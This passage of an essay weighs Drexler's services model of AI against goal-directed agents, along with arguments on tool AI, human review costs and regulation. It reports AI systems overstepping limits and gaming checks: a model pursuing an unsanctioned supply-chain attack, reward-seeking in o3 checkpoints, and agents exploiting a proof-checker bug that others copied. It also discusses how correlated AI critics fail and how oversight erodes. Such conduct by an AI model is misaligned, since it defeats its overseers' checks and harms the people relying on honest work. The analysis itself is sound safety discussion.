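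His January 2026 essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, extends the idea to superintelligent systems. It compares them to the institutions that sent spacecraft to the Moon, where no one person understood everything. It also argues that tasks with limits give a system little reason to seek power. For example, an agent with three weeks and £50,000 to find a site for the factory gains nothing from controlling a data centre next year.

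That is a good argument about what happens after the deadline, but it is less reassuring about the three weeks before it, when the agent may still find a restriction in its way. Claude Mythos 5 was working on an assigned task when it pursued its unsanctioned supply-chain attack. A deadline doesn't restrict the methods a system might use, even though it limits how far ahead the system has reason to plan.

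### What training selects for

Drexler's model would be harder to defend if every capable component tended to develop a drive to survive. *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (Drexler, 2025) argues that training does not produce such a drive by default. Animals that failed to stay alive left few descendants, so evolution shaped every animal ability to serve survival and reproduction. Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors on tasks, and developers keep the designs and datasets that lead to useful systems. Neither process favours a model for keeping itself running.

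Drexler compares AI systems to domestic animals, which people bred to be useful. Dairy cattle give far more milk than their wild ancestors did, but they depend on people to survive. In the same way, he expects training to produce "responsive agency", in which a system applies its intelligence when somebody gives it a task. Training a system to win a game, for example, doesn't train it to want to play often.

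Drexler acknowledges in a note to the essay that reinforcement learning, imitation of people, designs that maintain goals and economic pressure can produce goal-directed or even self-preserving behaviour. He calls this "contingent agency" because it depends on choices that developers could make differently. But reinforcement learning and training on human text are standard, so these exceptions cover much of current practice. Drexler has since said that the essay's title leaves out important qualifiers.

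His argument is convincing about survival but weaker about other goals. The reward-seeking that Højmark and colleagues found in the later o3 checkpoints had nothing to do with survival. Selection also continues after training, because companies keep offering the models that customers like. A model that made its users dependent on it might stay in service longer, even though nobody had trained it to survive. Drexler shares this worry, and is less concerned about AI systems that compete to survive than about systems that become very good at pleasing people in harmful ways, as social media feeds have done.

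### A company in which no part seeks profit

Even if no component has a goal of its own, the components may pursue one together, as in Carlsmith's example of a chief executive's planning divided among separate models. Suppose the models for proposing plans, predicting earnings and judging legality produce these results:

| Plan | Predicted yearly profit | Chance that judges would approve |
|---|---|---|
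| Open a second shop | £2 million | 99% |
| Cut delivery costs | £3 million | 97% |
| Hide fees in contracts | £5 million | 40% |

A few lines of ordinary code reject any plan with less than a 95% chance of approval, then select the most profitable of the rest, which here is cutting delivery costs. If the new delivery firm goes bankrupt, the earnings model lowers its forecast and the code switches to the plan for the second shop. The company therefore keeps pursuing profit despite obstacles. This meets Carlsmith's definition of agentic planning, although the earnings model itself doesn't favour gains over losses in its forecasts.

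The goal is in the rule that chooses among the plans. If somebody changed "highest profit" to "lowest emissions" and added a model to predict emissions, the company would steer towards lower emissions without anyone retraining the existing models. If a single network were trained to run the company instead, engineers would have to search for the goal with probes and could not change it by editing one line.

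A readable rule can still produce behaviour that nobody intended. Suppose the planning model proposes 1,000 plans, of which 200 are illegal, and every illegal plan would earn more than any legal one. The model that judges legality is good but wrongly approves 1% of illegal plans. If its mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one illegal plan gets through is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

The code will then choose an illegal plan because it looks for the highest profit. With only ten proposals, two of them illegal, the chance would be about 2%. A more productive planning model could therefore make a mostly lawful company mostly unlawful, even though nobody had changed the rule or given any model a bad goal.

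A second judge would help a lot if its mistakes were unrelated to the first judge's. The two judges would then both approve only one illegal plan in 10,000, and the chance that any of the 200 got through would fall back to about 2%. But if the second judge were a copy that made the same mistakes, the chance would still be 87%.

### Critics that make the same mistakes

Drexler relies on varied critics for this reason, and suggests that developers could vary them through training and prompts. Current systems may not be varied enough. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports an experiment indicating that AI systems are considerably more likely than people to reach the same judgements. It warns that a panel of AI reviewers could be less diverse than a human panel, even if each AI reviewer were better than a human one.

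*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, describes specialisation in today's groups of AI agents as often superficial. The agents may all be the same general model with different prompts, so the group gains speed from working in parallel but little from differences in expertise. A company could use models from several developers, but those models may share blind spots because they learned from much of the same text.

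Drexler also argues that components with opposing roles are unlikely to collude, especially if designers restrict their communication. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment by Paglieri and colleagues (2026) that gives some evidence for and against this claim. A group of agents had to prove mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. One discovered that a bug in the proof checker let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and other agents copied the trick. But some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott.

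The cheating could spread without any agent planning to corrupt the conference. The objectors behaved like Drexler's critics without being assigned that role, but they had no power to stop the cheats. Paglieri and colleagues think the objectors could have contained the cheating if they could have imposed penalties or called in the experimenters. This supports Drexler's view that a group's structure matters, but only if designers give the critics real authority.

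People also need to understand what the components are proposing. Drexler accepts that messages between models may be hard for people to interpret, even when they look like ordinary language. He thinks it is more important to understand a proposal than the process that produced it. This approach works for a bridge design, which engineers can check without knowing how a model produced it, but it works less well for a business plan whose main danger is a side effect that the description leaves out.

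The goal may be even harder to find if nobody designed the organisation. Genewein and colleagues suggest that AI services trading with one another could develop into "group agents" with aims that none of their members has. Such a market would have no central selection rule to read, so the services model makes goals easier to inspect only where people deliberately design how decisions are made.

### Tools that are easy to turn into agents

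Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued earlier for AI without goals in a 2012 essay, part of which appears in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. Users can ignore it or ask for another, and the program has no goal that would lead it to trick them into accepting its choice. Karnofsky called such a program a tool, meaning that it works out which action would score best and shows the result. An agent also carries out the action. He thought that even very general AI could work as a tool, because programmers can usually separate working out the best action from carrying it out.

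That separation also makes a tool easy to convert into an agent. Replacing "display the route" with "drive the route" turns a navigation program into something close to a self-driving car. Critics added that Google Maps is unusually simple. The winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, combined 107 algorithms, and its individual predictions would have been much harder to explain.

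Branwen (2016) argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools would lose to agents for two reasons. First, agents make better products. For example, people want to reach their destination, and good directions are only a substitute for being driven there. Second, agents learn better because they can choose what to learn from.

Suppose a material cracks above some temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees, and a program has to find that temperature to within about one degree. If somebody else picks the test temperatures at random, the program needs a thousand tests or more. If it can always test the middle of the remaining range, it needs only about ten, because each result halves the range and 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Branwen's more ambitious example is AlphaGo, which learned to play Go at a professional level from records of human games, but became superhuman only by playing against itself.

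Branwen adds that an agent can always match a tool by choosing not to act, at least if it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. This shows that having more options need not reduce performance, but the argument leaves out the work of checking that the agent will refrain. The argument about learning also doesn't require a lasting goal. The program that tests the material chooses its own experiments, but its only goal concerns the temperature, so it could be one of Drexler's services.

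Defenders of tools could once reply more convincingly that most of a system's intelligence could come from passive learning. In the models behind early versions of ChatGPT, predicting a fixed body of text used nearly all the computing power, and the training that made the model a useful assistant used little. But later training can now use as much computing power as pre-training, as Genewein and colleagues also report, so Branwen's argument about learning looks stronger than it did in 2022.

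Shah expected economic efficiency to favour goal-directed systems, but pointed out that this argument applies to a person and an AI system together. If the person decided each morning what the AI should do that day, the two could pursue a goal for years without the AI ever planning past the evening. Shah expected this arrangement to become harder to maintain if the AI became much more intelligent than the person, because letting the AI make most of the decisions would then be more efficient.

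### The cost of waiting for a person

Branwen's economic argument becomes stronger as AI gets faster, because a process can't take less time than its slowest step. Suppose a job takes ten hours, nine for the AI and one for a human reviewer. Removing the reviewer saves only 10% of the time. If the AI becomes a hundred times faster, its part takes about five minutes and the whole job takes about 65. Removing the reviewer would then make the job about twelve times faster.

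Human review may also become less useful. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, according to Branwen, people were increasingly losing games through their own mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

Chess is unusually well suited to automation because everyone agrees on what counts as winning. A company's owners may disagree about how much risk to take or which customers to serve, and a better planning model can't settle this for them. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) argues that human judgement is becoming the scarce resource in software work done by agents. It recommends that people review only changes that are disputed, carry serious risks or need somebody's authority.

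In the ten-hour job, reviewing only a tenth of the decisions would take six minutes instead of an hour, reducing the total time to about eleven minutes. Removing the reviewer would then make the job only about twice as fast, rather than twelve times faster. Drexler gave a similar answer in 2019, arguing that people could guide and monitor automated AI research without taking part in every step. However, a reviewer who sees only rare, difficult cases gets little practice with ordinary ones and may be poorly prepared when something goes wrong.

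### From chatbots to teams of agents

The history of language models supports Branwen's prediction about products. In 2020, within weeks of OpenAI giving outside developers access to GPT-3, someone reportedly connected it to a command line and tried to make it act on its own. ChatGPT, released in 2022, mainly answered questions. In 2025 OpenAI added ChatGPT agent, which could use websites and other software on a person's behalf. By 2026 developers were running teams of agents. Genewein and colleagues cite a project in which AI translated 500,000 lines of code from one programming language to another in under two weeks. A supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says companies are building agents for the ordinary business reason that users want them.

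By contrast, Drexler's *Framework for a Hypercapable World* describes these workflows as organised work on tasks, not as AI pursuing aims of its own. This description fits the code project well, because people chose the target language and the job was over when the program ran correctly. Some software designers are also building limits into their products. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes programs that work alone within declared limits but stop for human review at set points or when costs rise unexpectedly.

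Genewein and colleagues agree with Drexler that advanced AI need not be an agent, but they expect the systems with the greatest impact to be fully autonomous because human feedback is slow and expensive. As people correct a system less often, it has to rely more on its own objectives. *Agon* (2026) reports a similar problem in automated research, where most systems have a human "supervisor" or "collaborator", but few specify which decisions need human judgement.

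Both readings fit today's products, but they may diverge as tasks get longer. An instruction to run a company profitably for a year has an objective and a deadline, just like an instruction to fix a bug by this afternoon, but it limits the agent far less, leaving it to make thousands of decisions about money, staff and rivals. Running the company would still technically be a bounded service, but that would not be very reassuring. In *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, Owen Cotton-Barratt, a sympathetic reader, notes that Drexler has little to say about when people would want agents. Drexler might answer that he is describing an option, not predicting that people will choose it.

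A fair test would give a single agent and an open agency the same difficult project and equal computing power, then compare their cost, quality of work and rule violations. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* recommends a related comparison between human-led work, fully automated work, and automated work with selective human review. How much performance Drexler's structure would lose will remain unclear until somebody runs such tests on projects lasting months.

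### Favouring tools by law

If competition pushes companies towards agents, governments could try to change the incentives. In 2025 the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposed restricting AI that combines high autonomy, broad ability and high intelligence, while encouraging powerful tools that lack this combination. In a paper from the same year, cited by *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues argued that developers should not build fully autonomous agents.

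A rule requiring human approval for certain decisions would remove some of the advantage Branwen described. A company that kept its reviewers would no longer lose customers to local rivals that had dismissed theirs, though it could still lose them to companies in countries without the rule. The rule would also have to cover how people use a model, because the same model can answer questions in one product and act as an agent in another.

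Another objection, raised in *llms as a planning overhang*, is that if governments promoted tools that plan well but restricted agents, the first people to ignore the restriction could use the existing tools to build a very capable agent straight away. The post therefore considers the opposite policy, speeding up agents and slowing down tools, so that agents would arrive while planning tools were still weak. It is largely too late for that, because agents are already on sale and the models behind them plan well. A government that wanted to favour tools would now have to restrict products that people already use at work.
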